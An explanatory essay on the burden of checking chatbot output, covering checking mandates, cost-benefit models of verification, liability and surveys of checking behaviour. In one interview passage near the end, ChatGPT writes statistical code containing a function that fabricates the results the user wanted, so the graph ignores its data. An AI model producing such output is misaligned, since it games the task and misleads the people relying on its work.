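# The burden of checking AI output and who should bear it

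## What an instruction to check AI output asks of a person

AI chatbots answer questions in fluent prose, and some of what they write is false. The companies that build them, and many of the employers, journals and universities whose members use them, instruct people to check the output before using it. Such an instruction is a checking mandate, whether it appears in a contract clause, a staff policy or small print on a screen. A familiar example is the notice OpenAI shows ChatGPT users, which *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* (Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado, 2025) quoted as "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info".

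Obeying that notice takes more work than its length suggests. Suppose a driver who has just received a parking fine asks a chatbot how to contest it. The answer gives a deadline of 30 days, an address to write to, a list of accepted grounds and a warning that the fine goes up if the appeal fails. The driver now has to do the following:

1. Pick out the claims. The answer arrives as continuous advice, and the driver has to break it into statements that could each be true or false.
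2. Decide which of them matter. A wrong deadline could lose the appeal, while a slightly wrong name for the appeals office probably would not. The notice does not define "important".
3. Find a source, such as the city's website or the back of the ticket.
4. Judge the source. The page has to be current, cover this city and come from someone in a position to know.
5. Compare the claim with the source, including the details. Thirty days from the offence is a different deadline from thirty days after the letter arrives.
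6. Correct the error, along with anything already built on it, like a draft letter or a plan to wait for more evidence.

For a parking fine, all this might take a few minutes. The same steps apply to a chatbot's summary of the research on a drug, but the source may be behind a paywall, and judging it takes training.

### Hallucinations and AI Overviews

The notices warn about errors called hallucinations, which are false or invented statements, quotations or references that an AI system presents as fact. OpenAI's help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* lists examples including wrong dates and definitions, fabricated quotes and studies, and overconfident answers to ambiguous questions. The US Department of the Interior's *Policy on Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI)* (2026) briefly explains the cause to staff. A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, generates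 text from patterns in its training data. When those patterns are too thin to support a reliable answer, the model still produces its best estimate, and the wording may be as confident as usual.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on how users handle such errors, defines hallucination more narrowly, as plausible output that is unfaithful to the relevant source, policy, evidence base or decision context. By this definition, an airline's chatbot hallucinates if it misstates the airline's refund policy, even if the statement would be true of a different airline. To check the answer, a person therefore has to know which document governs the case.

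People also see AI-written answers without opening a chatbot, in the summaries with source links that Google places above its search results, called AI Overviews. According to Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, these appear when the company's systems determine that they would be especially helpful. Users cannot turn them off and can only select a "Web" filter after each search to see plain links. On the same page, Google warns that AI Overviews "can and will make mistakes" and asks readers to check important information in more than one place. Yet in a 2025 document about the feature, Google wrote that it had designed AI Overviews for queries where it has "high confidence in the quality of the responses". Both statements can be true, since a system can be right most of the time and still err, but a searcher who believes the claim of high confidence has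 less reason to act on the warning.

### Three meanings of "check"

Most mandates use "check", "review" or "verify" without defining them, but York University's *Information for Students* separates fact-checking, which compares specific details with credible sources, from critical evaluation, which concerns the overall quality of the output. In everyday use, "checking" covers at least three activities, which catch different errors. The parking example can illustrate all of them if the true deadline is 21 days and the chatbot's answer is 30.

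Reading for plausibility means checking whether an answer is coherent and fits what the reader already knows. It takes almost no effort and can expose a contradiction or an absurd figure, and an expert reading in their own field may catch much more. But 30 days is an ordinary deadline, and a driver who has never contested a fine has nothing to compare it with, so the driver misses the error. Blanchard and colleagues point out that correct and hallucinated responses can be equally fluent, confident and coherent. They also reserve "verification" for checking against at least one other source. In their terms, reading for plausibility can produce scepticism, which may or may not lead to verification.

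If the model garbled what it retrieved, a person can catch the error by opening the cited source. For example, if an answer gives the wrong deadline but links to the city's page, which lists it as 21 days, anyone who reads the page will see the mismatch. Anthropic's *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses. What's going on?*, a help page for users of its chatbot, Claude, adds that the original website may contain context missing from the chatbot's summary.

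This kind of check only works if there is a source to open. Google's *View related sources from Gemini Apps* tells users of its Gemini chatbot that not all responses include links. The British Columbia government's *Policy on the use of generative AI* warns employees that the sources a tool supplies "may not be real or correct". *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) argues more generally that a model that can make a mistake in its answer can make the same kind of mistake in the accompanying citation. A careful reader can catch a bad citation, but has to do the work the citation was supposed to save.

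A source can also be wrong even when it exists and the AI reports it accurately. Suppose the link leads to a motoring blog whose author wrote "30 days" before the city shortened the limit. The answer matches the blog, and the driver who checks the link still misses the deadline.

Independent verification catches this error. It means checking a claim against a source that does not derive from the AI answer or share its origin. For the driver, that could be the city's current regulations or the terms printed on the ticket. A second blog whose author copied the first would not be independent, although it might look like confirmation. Another answer from the same system would not be independent either, so Google's advice to ask several versions of a question has limited value here. Rephrasing may expose an inconsistency, but a model can repeat the same mistake each time.

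Product design can make one kind of check easier than another. In 2024 Google offered Gemini users a "Double-check response" button, which ran a web search and highlighted statements in green where it found similar content and in orange where it found content likely to differ. The pages it linked to were not necessarily the ones used for the original answer, so the button came closer to an independent check than a list of citations does. Google's current help article instead describes a Sources button, which opens the links attached to the answer.

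### Who issues the mandates, and on what terms

AI companies write the duty to check output into their contracts. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) include the sentence "You must evaluate Output for accuracy and appropriateness for your use case". In *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, Treude (2026) compared 14 policy documents covering nine AI coding tools and found that the providers consistently give users rights in the output while leaving them responsible for its correctness. The products rarely display this duty, so a developer may see it only when creating an account. Microsoft's consumer terms for its Copilot assistant went further. ITPro reported in 2026 that they included the warning "Don't rely on Copilot for important advice" and a line describing the product as for entertainment only, which Microsoft agreed it needed to update.

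The UK Department for Work and Pensions has a rule typical among employers. Its *Artificial Intelligence Security Policy*, updated in April 2026, states that "Users must check the accuracy, reliability, and credibility of AI output". In medical research, many journals follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose *Use of AI by Authors* states that "Authors should carefully review and edit the AI-generated content". At universities, the rule may depend on the school. Columbia Law School, in a policy effective from August 2026, makes students responsible for "independently verifying the validity of any AI-generated sources, authorities, and other outputs".

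| Issuer | Does the rule explain how to check? | Penalty for not checking |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, terms of use | Barely: "human review as appropriate" | None specific to checking, though OpenAI may suspend an account for any breach of the terms |
| Department for Work and Pensions | No | Line managers act under the department's discipline policy |
| US Department of the Interior | Yes: ask for references, give context in prompts, validate against independent sources | None stated |
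| ICMJE | In part: full citations for quoted material, and no AI output as a primary source | None stated for poor checking; hiding AI use may count as misconduct |
| Columbia Law School | In part: review any authority before citing it | An inquiry, then an informal resolution or a referral |

None of these rules sets aside time for checking. A software company can hardly give its customers time, but an employer can, and an employer that introduces AI to save hours has some reason to count the hours that checking takes. The nearest thing to a contribution from employers is training. The Australian Government's *Using public generative AI tools safely and responsibly* says staff should take training in how to assess AI output critically.

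Even the more detailed instructions leave gaps. An employee at the US Department of the Interior who asks a chatbot for its references has not yet checked anything, because OpenAI lists references to nonexistent sources among the hallucinations a chatbot can produce. The useful part of the department's advice is to validate the output against independent sources. Columbia University's *Generative AI Policy* similarly calls for confirmation "from additional sources", but does not explain how to tell whether those sources are independent.

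The rules also differ in what counts as compliance. The UK Department for Work and Pensions asks staff to verify output "to the best of their ability", which requires effort but doesn't guarantee accuracy. Two Canadian rules come closer to requiring an accurate result. The B.C. government requires employees to review outputs to ensure that they are accurate, and the University of British Columbia's *Graduate Education and Generative AI* holds graduate students entirely responsible for the accuracy of AI-made material, with possible misconduct proceedings for violations. A person who checks diligently and misses a well-hidden error has met the Department's standard but could still fall short of the Canadian ones.

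Contracts with AI companies also put the financial consequences on the user. Under its consumer terms, OpenAI provides output at the user's "sole risk" and limits its total liability to the greater of $100 or what the user paid for the service over the previous 12 months. Business customers agree in a separate contract that they are "solely responsible" for evaluating output. Courts may not fully enforce such terms.

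### The case for placing the duty on users

The best argument for the mandates is that only the user knows what the answer is for. A novelist may need a parking deadline only as background detail, while a wrong one could cost a driver money, and the provider receives the same question from both. If the provider checked every answer to the standard the driver needs, it would spend much of its effort on answers that nobody acts on. The phrase "for your use case" in OpenAI's terms fits this reasoning.

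Professionals have a further reason to accept the duty because they already had it. A lawyer who signs a court filing vouches for its contents, whoever drafted them, and courts have sanctioned lawyers for filing AI-invented citations. Maitra and colleagues criticise the ChatGPT notice for shifting the burden of verification onto users, but they accept that those penalties were right. Journal papers are similar, since an AI tool cannot be held accountable for a paper and its human authors can. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, part of a section that ICMJE (2026) added to its recommendations in January, makes humans ultimately responsible because AI can generate authoritative-sounding output that is incorrect, incomplete or biased.

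*Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) extends the case to ordinary users. It expects people to click warnings away as they do cookie banners, and concludes that the best long-term remedy is to teach users to doubt answers and verify sources. It compares this to the general media competence that protects people from online scams. The comparison seems only partly right, because a scam email usually asks for something odd, while a wrong deadline in an otherwise sensible answer gives the reader no cue to doubt it.

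A practical argument also supports keeping the notices while models improve. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a 2025 interview reported by the Free Press Journal that OpenAI would go on advising users to double-check "until we are provably more reliable than a human expert across all domains". That standard is so high that a model could become far more accurate without meeting it. Microsoft's design guidance *Make clear how well the system can do what it can do* presents the notices as a way to reduce overreliance, but cautions that such measures can backfire and need testing with actual users.

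These arguments support some parts of the duty better than others. Knowing the stakes helps the driver decide which claims matter, but it does not help with finding or judging a good source, and people often turn to a chatbot because they lack the knowledge to do that. Providers can test where their systems tend to fail, which an individual user cannot easily do. Blanchard and colleagues note that general disclaimers do not identify the responses that need checking, and users surveyed for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) preferred specific guidance to vague warnings. The argument from choice is also weaker for AI Overviews, since a person who runs a Google search may not have asked for an AI answer.

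So whether the mandates are workable depends largely on whether the person told to check can do so without needing an unreasonable amount of time, skill, money or access. The driver with the city's website open almost certainly can. It is much less clear whether a patient reading a summary of drug trials can, or a civil servant with forty AI-drafted pages to get through by the end of the day.

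## Models of what checking costs and when it is worth doing

If an AI system is usually right, most checks of its answers find nothing wrong. Checking can still be worthwhile, because catching one error can justify many checks that find nothing. But nobody has time to check everything, so people need a way to decide which answers to check and how long to spend on each.

### The basic condition

Start with a single claim in an AI answer. Let p be the chance that the claim is wrong, and L the loss if someone acts on the error. A check costs c, counting time, money and access, and catches an error with probability d. Checks can also fail in the other direction, when someone ends up rejecting a claim that was true. Let f be the chance of that, and M the loss that follows. The check is worth making when

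**p·d·L − (1 − p)·f·M > c**

The first term is the average loss that the check prevents, and the second is the average harm from false alarms.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that 5% of claims like this one are wrong, that a check catches 80% of the errors, that acting on an error costs $200, and that the check never raises a false alarm. The check then prevents 0.05 × 0.8 × $200 = $8 of expected loss. For a person whose time is worth $40 an hour, that justifies up to 12 minutes. Changing one or two of the invented figures changes the answer a good deal:

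| Situation | Value of the check | Time it justifies |
|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | $8.00 | 12 minutes |
| Only 1% of claims are wrong | $1.60 | 2.4 minutes |
| 5% are wrong, but only $20 of the loss falls on the user | $0.80 | 1.2 minutes |
| 5% are wrong, and the check rejects 5% of true claims at a loss of $100 each | $3.25 | 4.9 minutes |
| 1% are wrong, with the same false alarms | −$3.35 | None |

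In the last row, the check would leave the person worse off even if it took no time. When errors are rare, nearly everything a person checks is true, so wrongly rejecting even a small share of true claims does more harm than catching the errors does good. Finding out how often real checks mislead people in this way requires experiments.

The formula is hard to use because the person checking seldom knows p or d. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, studied the AI rules of the New York courts and divided AI failure into how often it happens, how severe it is, and how likely someone is to catch it (roughly p, L and d). Williams found no body of evidence on legal AI that covers all three. A lawyer may have a good idea of how much an error would harm the client, but the rules also expect the lawyer to know a tool's limits, and nobody has measured those task by task.

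### How long to keep looking

The condition treats a check as one step with a fixed cost, but in practice people can check a little or a lot. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a formal model of workers who hand tasks to AI, assumes that the first bit of effort catches the obvious errors. A more thorough check requires more demanding work, such as redoing a calculation, comparing outside sources or consulting an expert. The model allows the cost to rise faster and faster as the check gets more thorough.

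Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, used the mathematics of search to work out when a person should stop. Suppose that a draft has an error in it and that finding the error takes k minutes on average, with the same chance of success in each minute of looking. Finding it saves L − R minutes, where L is the time a missed error would cost later and R is the time a repair takes now. Another minute of checking is worth spending only while the chance that an undiscovered error remains is above

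**k / (L − R)**

In Lijo's example, an error takes 5 minutes to find and 10 to repair, but wastes ten hours if it gets through. Catching one therefore saves 590 minutes, and checking is worthwhile only if more than 5/590 of drafts, or about 0.85%, contain an error. Above that threshold, the best checking time is 5 minutes times the natural logarithm of the error rate divided by the threshold. That is about 12 minutes when 10% of drafts are wrong, 9 minutes at 5%, and less than a minute at 1%.

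In this model, a better AI system does not at first make the finished work more accurate. The worker stops checking at the same level of remaining risk, whatever the initial risk was, so a better system shortens the checking but does not reduce the number of missed errors. Accuracy improves only once the system is good enough to leave unchecked. Making errors easier to find improves accuracy sooner. If sources or tests halve the search time in Lijo's example, they also halve the number of missed errors.

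These exact results depend on the assumption about how searches go, and Lijo shows that the number of missed errors changes under other assumptions. Even then, trusting the AI too much never makes a worker slower or more accurate, and usually makes them faster and less accurate. In the example, someone who believes the AI errs a tenth as often as it does saves about 12 minutes of checking on each task, but ends up 33.5 minutes behind once the extra errors are counted. Someone who believes it errs ten times more often than it does loses only about 7 minutes.

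Lijo also tested this on an AI reviewer that checked briefs containing figures from company filings. When the prompt understated the drafter's error rate by a factor of ten, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs. When the prompt gave the true rate, it let none through. The test covered only one model, with explicit costs in its prompt, and people may respond differently.

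In the same example, being 95% confident that the error rate is below the threshold, and so that the system is good enough to use without checking, requires checking 352 drafts of the same kind and finding no errors. A person who asks a chatbot three legal questions a year will never check that many. A provider or a large employer could run the test and publish the result, but would have to repeat the test when the model changed.

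### Cheap checks and expensive ones

Review time also limits how much work AI can save. If a report takes 90 minutes to write by hand and 30 to check, an instant and flawless AI draft makes the job only three times faster. Lijo applied this reasoning to GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks. OpenAI's announcement said frontier models were roughly 100 times faster than experts, but the time an expert needs to review each output caps the speedup from GPT-5 at 3.6 times. The GDPval paper's own estimates, which also include the time to redo failed outputs, range from 1.12 to 1.39 times. A more accurate model than GPT-5, which is now old, would get closer to the cap but could not raise it unless experts spent less time reviewing each output.

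The important comparison is therefore between the time a check takes and the time it would take to do the work. Williams distinguishes errors of commission, such as an invented case or a misquoted judgment, from errors of omission, such as a controlling case that the AI never mentioned. A lawyer can test for errors of commission by comparing the draft with the record, but can find omissions only by redoing the research, because nothing in the draft points to them.

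| AI output | What a check involves | Compared with doing the work |
|---|---|---|
| Code for which tests already exist | Running the tests | Much cheaper, for the errors that the tests cover |
| A case citation | Looking the case up in a legal database | Much cheaper |
| A statement of what the case decided | Reading the judgment | Cheaper, especially with a link to the passage |
| A one-page brief with figures from company filings | Comparing the figures with the filings | 34 minutes, with corrections, against 90 in a hypothetical case from Lijo |
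| A survey of all the relevant cases | Searching for the ones it missed | About the same |

One output can fall into several rows. MIT Sloan reports, from research by Catalini and co-authors, that AI adoption has clustered in areas where people can check outputs quickly, such as summarizing text. Summaries seem to fit this only in part, because a reader can check a suspicious sentence against the original within a minute, but has to read the whole document to find out whether the summary left out an important exception. The summary was meant to make that reading unnecessary.

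Williams lists five options for lawyers when checking is expensive: decline the task, do it without AI, give the AI only the parts whose output they can check, pay for a full check, or check what they can and accept the remaining risk. Splitting the task seems like good advice outside law too. The driver with the parking fine could let a chatbot draft the appeal but get the deadline from the ticket.

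### The verification-value paradox

Yuvaraj (2025), who teaches law at the University of Auckland, argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* that any gain in efficiency from AI in legal practice comes with a correspondingly greater need to verify its output by hand, so the net value to lawyers is often negligible. Yuvaraj's reasons are that AI models have no built-in connection to the facts and that lawyers cannot see how a model reached its answer. Since lawyers must stand behind everything they submit, they have to verify all of it.

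Above the Law's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii* gives the example of a lawyer who hands an AI system a research job that would normally take ten hours and gets back 25 citations. The lawyer must confirm that each case exists and supports the point, which the article guesses could take eight hours or more. At eight hours, that is about 19 minutes per case, and the lawyer would save only two hours.

*GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox*, published on the Canadian legal website Slaw, replies that Yuvaraj has no data for this claim. Yuvaraj's paper doesn't study practitioners or measure how long lawyers spend on each step. Lawyers already verify junior colleagues' memos and experts' reports, so some of the checking would have happened anyway. The gains also vary by task, and a firm that finds AI useless for legal research may still save time by editing a rough AI draft of a letter. The Slaw article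 adds that the paradox relies on dated studies of hallucination. But the article contains hardly any measurement either, and mentions only one study of firms in passing.

A practising lawyer objected in the comments that AI creates a new kind of checking. Someone looking for an invented case will never find it and may search for a long time before giving up, whereas a citation from a textbook at least leads to a real judgment. The objection is fair for a lawyer with patchy access to case law. With a comprehensive database, the search should be short, and Williams describes citation checking as a well-defined task with adequate tools.

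The paradox is weakest in its claim that checking grows "correspondingly" with the time saved. Yuvaraj (2025), in *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI*, a shorter commentary that calls the paradox a hypothesis, reasoned that this happens because more trust in AI makes mistakes more harmful to clients. But the harm from a mistake depends mainly on what the client does with the advice. A badly drafted clause in a merger agreement does the same damage whether the draft took a minute or a day. Higher stakes justify longer checks, so the paradox may well hold for research that a lawyer will put before a court, where every authority matters, but it doesn't follow for legal work in general.

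Williams offers what looks like a stronger version of the argument. American Bar Association guidance lets a lawyer verify less if earlier testing gives a reasonable basis for relying on a tool. A lawyer who cannot run such a test has no grounds for verifying less, and must either check everything or take a risk of unknown size. On this account, the savings could be small even with an excellent tool, because the lawyer cannot tell that it is excellent.

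### Vigilance when errors are rare

If models keep getting better, the formula implies that people should check less, and to some extent they would be right to. Rowe (2026), in *"Always verify AI" trains students to trust it more, not less*, argued that improvement also has a worse effect. Institutions tell students to verify everything partly in the hope that students will catch the AI's errors and learn to distrust it. As models improve, the errors that remain are plausible and well written, and they tend to be in subjects where checking was always hard. Students therefore check, find nothing, and trust the system a little more each time. Rowe thinks that mandatory checking leads to what psychologists call extinction, the fading of a habit that no longer brings a reward.

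Another invented example shows why this could be serious. Suppose an older system makes 50 errors in 1,000 answers, and a student who checks every answer catches 40. A newer system makes only 20 errors, but they are subtler and the student catches 5. The student sees an error rate of 0.5%, when the true rate is 2%. Although the newer system makes fewer errors, 15 get past the student instead of 10. People see only the errors they catch, so a fall in d looks like a fall in p.

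Rowe presents an argument but no data, and only records of behaviour can settle whether people check less as errors become rare. The comparison with satellite navigation is still helpful. Drivers learn how far to trust it because they notice a wrong turn within minutes and it does little harm, whereas a false claim in an essay may never come to light. Rowe would teach students to distinguish claims they can check independently from those they can accept only by trusting the source, and to practise checking where it does turn up errors.

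### Losses that fall on other people

The formula's result also depends on whose loss is counted. Lijo imagines two analysts with the same AI draft, which contains two wrong figures. One spends 34 minutes checking and correcting it. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in six minutes. The second analyst is faster, but has in effect passed 28 minutes of work to whoever finds the mistakes.

*AI Debt* (2026), a preprint, adapts the software engineers' idea of technical debt to describe the correction work that builds up when people produce AI material faster than they validate it. This work often falls to people who did not produce the material, including judges, teachers, peer reviewers, managers and clients. The preprint's proposed remedies include review before work moves on, automated tests of citations, and rights for the people who receive the material. It is a conceptual framework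 and does not estimate the size of the problem.

In the earlier example, a user who bore $20 of a $200 loss had reason to spend 1.2 minutes checking instead of 12. Lijo's model shows the same effect on a larger scale. If the worker bears only one of the ten hours lost to a missed error, the error rate at which checking becomes worthwhile rises from 0.85% to 10%. That worker could sensibly accept drafts without checking them from a system that gets one in ten wrong, though everyone downstream would be worse off.

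Penalties can put the loss back on the person who skipped the check. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) attributes lawyers' continued checking to court sanctions, malpractice claims and damage to reputation, which together make skipping the check worse for them than doing it. Despite this incentive, courts still find invented cases in filings. A penalty raises L for the user but does not change c or d. When a New York judge adopts the court system's model rule on AI, litigants without lawyers have the same duty to review their filings as attorneys do, but they are less likely to do it well.

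### The same check, ten thousand times

If 10,000 readers of a web page each spend five minutes checking the same claim, they spend 833 hours in total. Each reader may be acting sensibly, since five minutes costs $3.33 at $40 an hour and the check in the first example was worth $8. But the publisher could have checked the claim once, and even a full day's work would have cost about 1% as much as the readers' combined time.

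When the stakes are smaller, the waste comes instead from too little checking. If the error would cost each reader $5, a check is worth only 20 cents, or 18 seconds of the reader's time, and nobody bothers. Across 10,000 readers, the preventable loss is still $2,000, enough to pay for 50 hours of a fact-checker's time. No single reader has a reason to do a check that would be worth doing for all of them together.

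This reasoning suits published pages better than private chats. A chatbot writes each answer on request, so its provider cannot check the answer in advance, though it can check facts that come up often, such as parking deadlines in large cities. Central checking also has a drawback. If the publisher gets a fact wrong, all 10,000 readers get it wrong, whereas if readers did their own checking, one suspicious reader might have noticed the error and complained.

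*VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of what it would take for software to do the central checking. The benchmark measures how much work false news articles create for fact-checkers. It has 5,880 articles from seven AI models, on 60 topics in six areas: health, politics, public safety, finance, identity groups and the environment. An AI judge scored features such as how authoritative each article looked and how much effort a check would take. The researchers compared the judge with two human annotators on a sample of 100 articles. Separately, an AI agent with web search tried to verify the articles' claims and the people and organizations they named.

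Checking a false article cost the agent between 3 and 169 times as much as generating it. On average, an article cost 1.45 US cents to generate and 17.86 cents to check, with web searches making up about two thirds of the cost of checking. The highest ratios are mostly due to how cheap some models are. Checking cost between 15 and 22 cents whichever model generated the article, while generating it cost from 0.13 cents with Grok 4.1 Fast to 4.34 cents with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

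These figures are the cost of having a machine check deliberate falsehoods. They do not measure what it costs a person to check an ordinary chatbot answer, in which most of the claims may be true and only one or two may matter. At $40 an hour, 18 cents pays for 16 seconds of a person's time. A provider could afford a great many machine checks at that price if they worked. But the agent could search only public information, and it tended to leave more claims unsettled in the articles that the judge had rated most costly to verify. Some of those claims would have needed an expert.

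### When a layperson cannot check at all

The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that much of what people believe is beyond their power to verify. A layperson who accepts a claim on an expert's word has not done the research behind it, and may lack the training or talent ever to do it. They may be unable to judge the expert's evidence, or even to understand it. Hardwig, for example, believed that relativity theory was correct but could not read the books that supported it.

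Hardwig argues that a layperson who tries to check the expert instead will expose only the more obvious quacks, because judging a doctor's competence generally takes a doctor's knowledge. A patient can sensibly ask other physicians about a cardiologist, but that means relying on more experts. Researchers are in the same position. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how a given number in it came about. Scientists rarely repeat one another's experiments unless the result is important and something about it seems wrong.

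Hardwig concludes that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. A patient should not diagnose themselves after a little reading, because their diagnosis would be less reliable than the doctor's. In the formula, a layperson who checks a technical claim may have a low d and a high f, meaning they catch few errors and reject some true claims. The patient with an AI summary of drug trials is close to Hardwig's case, and more free time would not solve the problem.

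Hardwig argues that deference is rational when a person has good reason to think the expert has done the necessary inquiry, not merely when the expert sounds authoritative. A chain of people relying on one another must end with someone who has the evidence. Hardwig grants that impostors will sometimes fool a careful layperson, and that disagreement among experts may leave the layperson with no rational way to choose. It may therefore be useful for a reader of an AI answer to ask who vouches for the claim. Fluent wording doesn't help answer that question, but the name of a hospital or medical regulator does, provided the institution really issued the statement.

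### The cheapest cost avoider

If the reader often can't do the check, the question becomes who should pay when an error gets through. Lawyers and economists have studied a similar question about accidents. Guido Calabresi's 1970 book *The Costs of Accidents* shaped how scholars of tort law, the law of compensation for harm, discuss it. Coleman, in *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents*, credits the book with much of the field's vocabulary, including "cheapest cost avoider".

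*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) summarizes the idea that, on grounds of economic efficiency, the law should minimize the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. That suggests placing the loss on the party that "can most cheaply avoid" it, whether or not that party made the mistake. A party that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent only those that cost less to prevent than to pay for.

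*Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972), by Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff, compares its own test, which draws on the idea of the cheapest cost avoider, with the Learned Hand test for negligence. Under the Hand test, a party is at fault if it failed to take a precaution that would have cost less than the harm the precaution could be expected to prevent. The checking condition has much the same form, with c as the cost of the precaution. A court that applies the Hand test has to make this comparison itself after the event, whereas strict liability makes a party pay regardless of fault and so leaves that party to make the comparison in advance.

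The cheapest avoider of an error in AI output depends on the error. A provider with access to a legal database could automatically look up every case its system cites before a user sees the answer, which is likely to cost less than having thousands of lawyers do it by hand. If a chatbot gives a driver the appeal deadline for the wrong city, the driver may be better placed to catch the mistake, because they have the ticket in hand and know what a late appeal would cost. For a false statement on a popular web page, the cheapest avoider is probably the publisher.

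Often nobody will be sure which party should act. Calabresi and Melamed suggest then placing the loss on whoever can most easily get the right party to act, by paying them if necessary. This favours placing the loss on providers as a starting point, because an AI company can hire fact-checkers or license a database, while its users would struggle to band together and pay the company to be more careful. If bargaining were free and everyone perfectly informed, the parties could reach an efficient arrangement wherever the loss first fell, but Calabresi and Melamed point out that nobody assumes those conditions in practice. OpenAI's consumer terms instead leave the risk with users and cap what they can recover.

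If providers had to pay for every loss, users might stop taking easy precautions, and a provider that couldn't tell the novelist's question from the driver's might refuse to answer either. Formal models of liability examine this trade-off. Calabresi and Melamed also consider the distribution of wealth, not just efficiency, as a ground for allocating losses. Even if a tenant without a lawyer could check a citation more easily than an AI company could, a society might prefer that the company bear the loss, because the tenant can't afford to.

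## Surveys and browsing records of how often people check

Researchers have measured how often people check AI output by asking them and by recording what they click on, and the two methods give very different results. In an American survey from May 2025, three quarters of those who answered a question about checking AI output said they do it at least sometimes. In browsing records from March 2025, Americans clicked on a source cited in a Google AI summary in about 1% of visits to pages with such a summary. Both figures can be accurate because they count different things, but the surveys probably also overstate how careful people are.

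### What people say

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* reports a survey of 1,503 people by Patrick Gage Kelley and colleagues at Google and the Ad Council Research Institute, which is part of an American non-profit that makes public service advertising. The researchers asked, in an open-ended question, whether people check results from AI and, if so, why and how. Of the 890 people who gave relevant answers, 75% said they check at least sometimes, including 13% who said "always", and 24% said they check rarely or not at all.

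Only 25% described comparing the output with other sources, which is what most checking mandates seem to require. The true share is probably higher, because people wrote their own answers and many said only that they check. Some of them may well run a search every time. Some of the checking people described had little to do with facts, such as reading the output over for grammar and tone or making sure that the AI had understood the question. And 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts something they already know, which means they read for plausibility first and verify only if something seems wrong.

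The reasons people gave for not checking mostly fit the cost-benefit account. Some use AI only for entertainment or for tasks too minor to be worth the time. Others said checking defeats the purpose of using AI: "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step." Some trust AI, occasionally on poor grounds, such as the belief that a system with access to the entire internet must be right. Others checked at first, came to trust the results and now feel less need to check, which is roughly what Rowe predicted. A one-off survey cannot show how common that change is, because measuring it would take records of the same people over months.

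Kelley and colleagues also gave people sample notices and two virtual highlighters, one for wording they liked or found helpful and one for wording they didn't. The preference for specific guidance over vague warnings came from this exercise. Most people already knew that AI makes mistakes, and many wanted to know how to check for them. One asked for "Suggestions on how to do that quickly and easily", and others wanted to know what percentage of answers contain errors and which subjects are more reliable. In terms of the checking condition, the first request is for a lower c and the others are for an estimate of p, but a notice like "check important info" provides neither.

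Google makes products that carry such notices, so its researchers' advice deserves some suspicion where it suits the company. Kelley and colleagues recommend telling users that the models are improving, because people liked that wording, and avoiding repeated warnings. But people can like the wording without becoming more careful after reading it. To their credit, the researchers also say they are wary of putting too much of the burden on users.

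*Alignment Debt* (2025), by Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys of YUX Design, reported an even higher figure from Kenya and Nigeria. The paper is about the extra work people do to make AI systems usable in places the designers did not have in mind. Of the 411 AI users surveyed, 282 in Kenya and 129 in Nigeria, 84.6% said they cross-check answers against an outside source. They most often used Google, and the typical person consulted one source. This is a fairly weak check, especially since a Google search may put an AI Overview at the top of the page, in which case the person is comparing one AI answer with another.

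The 84.6% figure is weak evidence about Kenyans and Nigerians in general. The team recruited through social media adverts and through university and professional networks, and 95% of respondents were under 35 and 85% were educated beyond secondary school. The team also counted as a checker anyone who named an outside source, however rarely that person used it. Of the respondents who complained of wrong answers, misinformation or missing sources, 91.5% cross-checked, compared with 80.8% of the rest. Bad experiences may have made these respondents more careful, or they may have found more problems because they were already careful.

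Other surveys seem to show less checking. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) cites a global study by the accounting firm KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying it. It also cites an index from EY, another accounting firm, in which less than a third of users regularly verified output. Neither figure has to contradict the 75%, because the surveys measure different things. Someone who checks on some days but not others checks "at least sometimes" and also relies on output without verifying it, and probably doesn't verify "regularly".

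### When people give up

Interviews give a better idea of what people do when checking takes too much effort. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (Viana, Erickson and colleagues, 2026) reports hour-long interviews with 36 graduate student workers at an American research university in the summer of 2025. All but one used AI, and 31 described verifying its output outside the AI system. But 22 had stopped using it for particular tasks because writing prompts and then checking and repairing the answers took more effort than the task was worth.

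One student, P27 in the paper, stopped asking AI to find research papers because it kept inventing them. Sifting out the fakes would have taken at least as long as finding real papers without AI. The student kept using AI for writing. People seem to compare the time it takes to check AI's work with the time it takes to do the work themselves quite sensibly, without a formula.

They can only make it when they notice the errors, though. Another student, P33, used ChatGPT to write statistical code and then saw that a graph stayed the same whatever data went into it. The AI had added a function that generated the results the student wanted, and the student had accepted the code without noticing. If the graph had changed a little each time, P33 might have gone on believing that the tool saved time.

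### What people click on

Checking an AI answer can involve more than opening its links, but opening them leaves a record. The *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), from the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at the University of Oxford, relies on people's own accounts of how often they do this. The institute surveyed about 2,000 people in each of six countries in June and July 2025. Among those who had seen an AI answer in their search results in the past week, 33% said they always or often click through to the sources, 37% said sometimes, and 28% said rarely or never.

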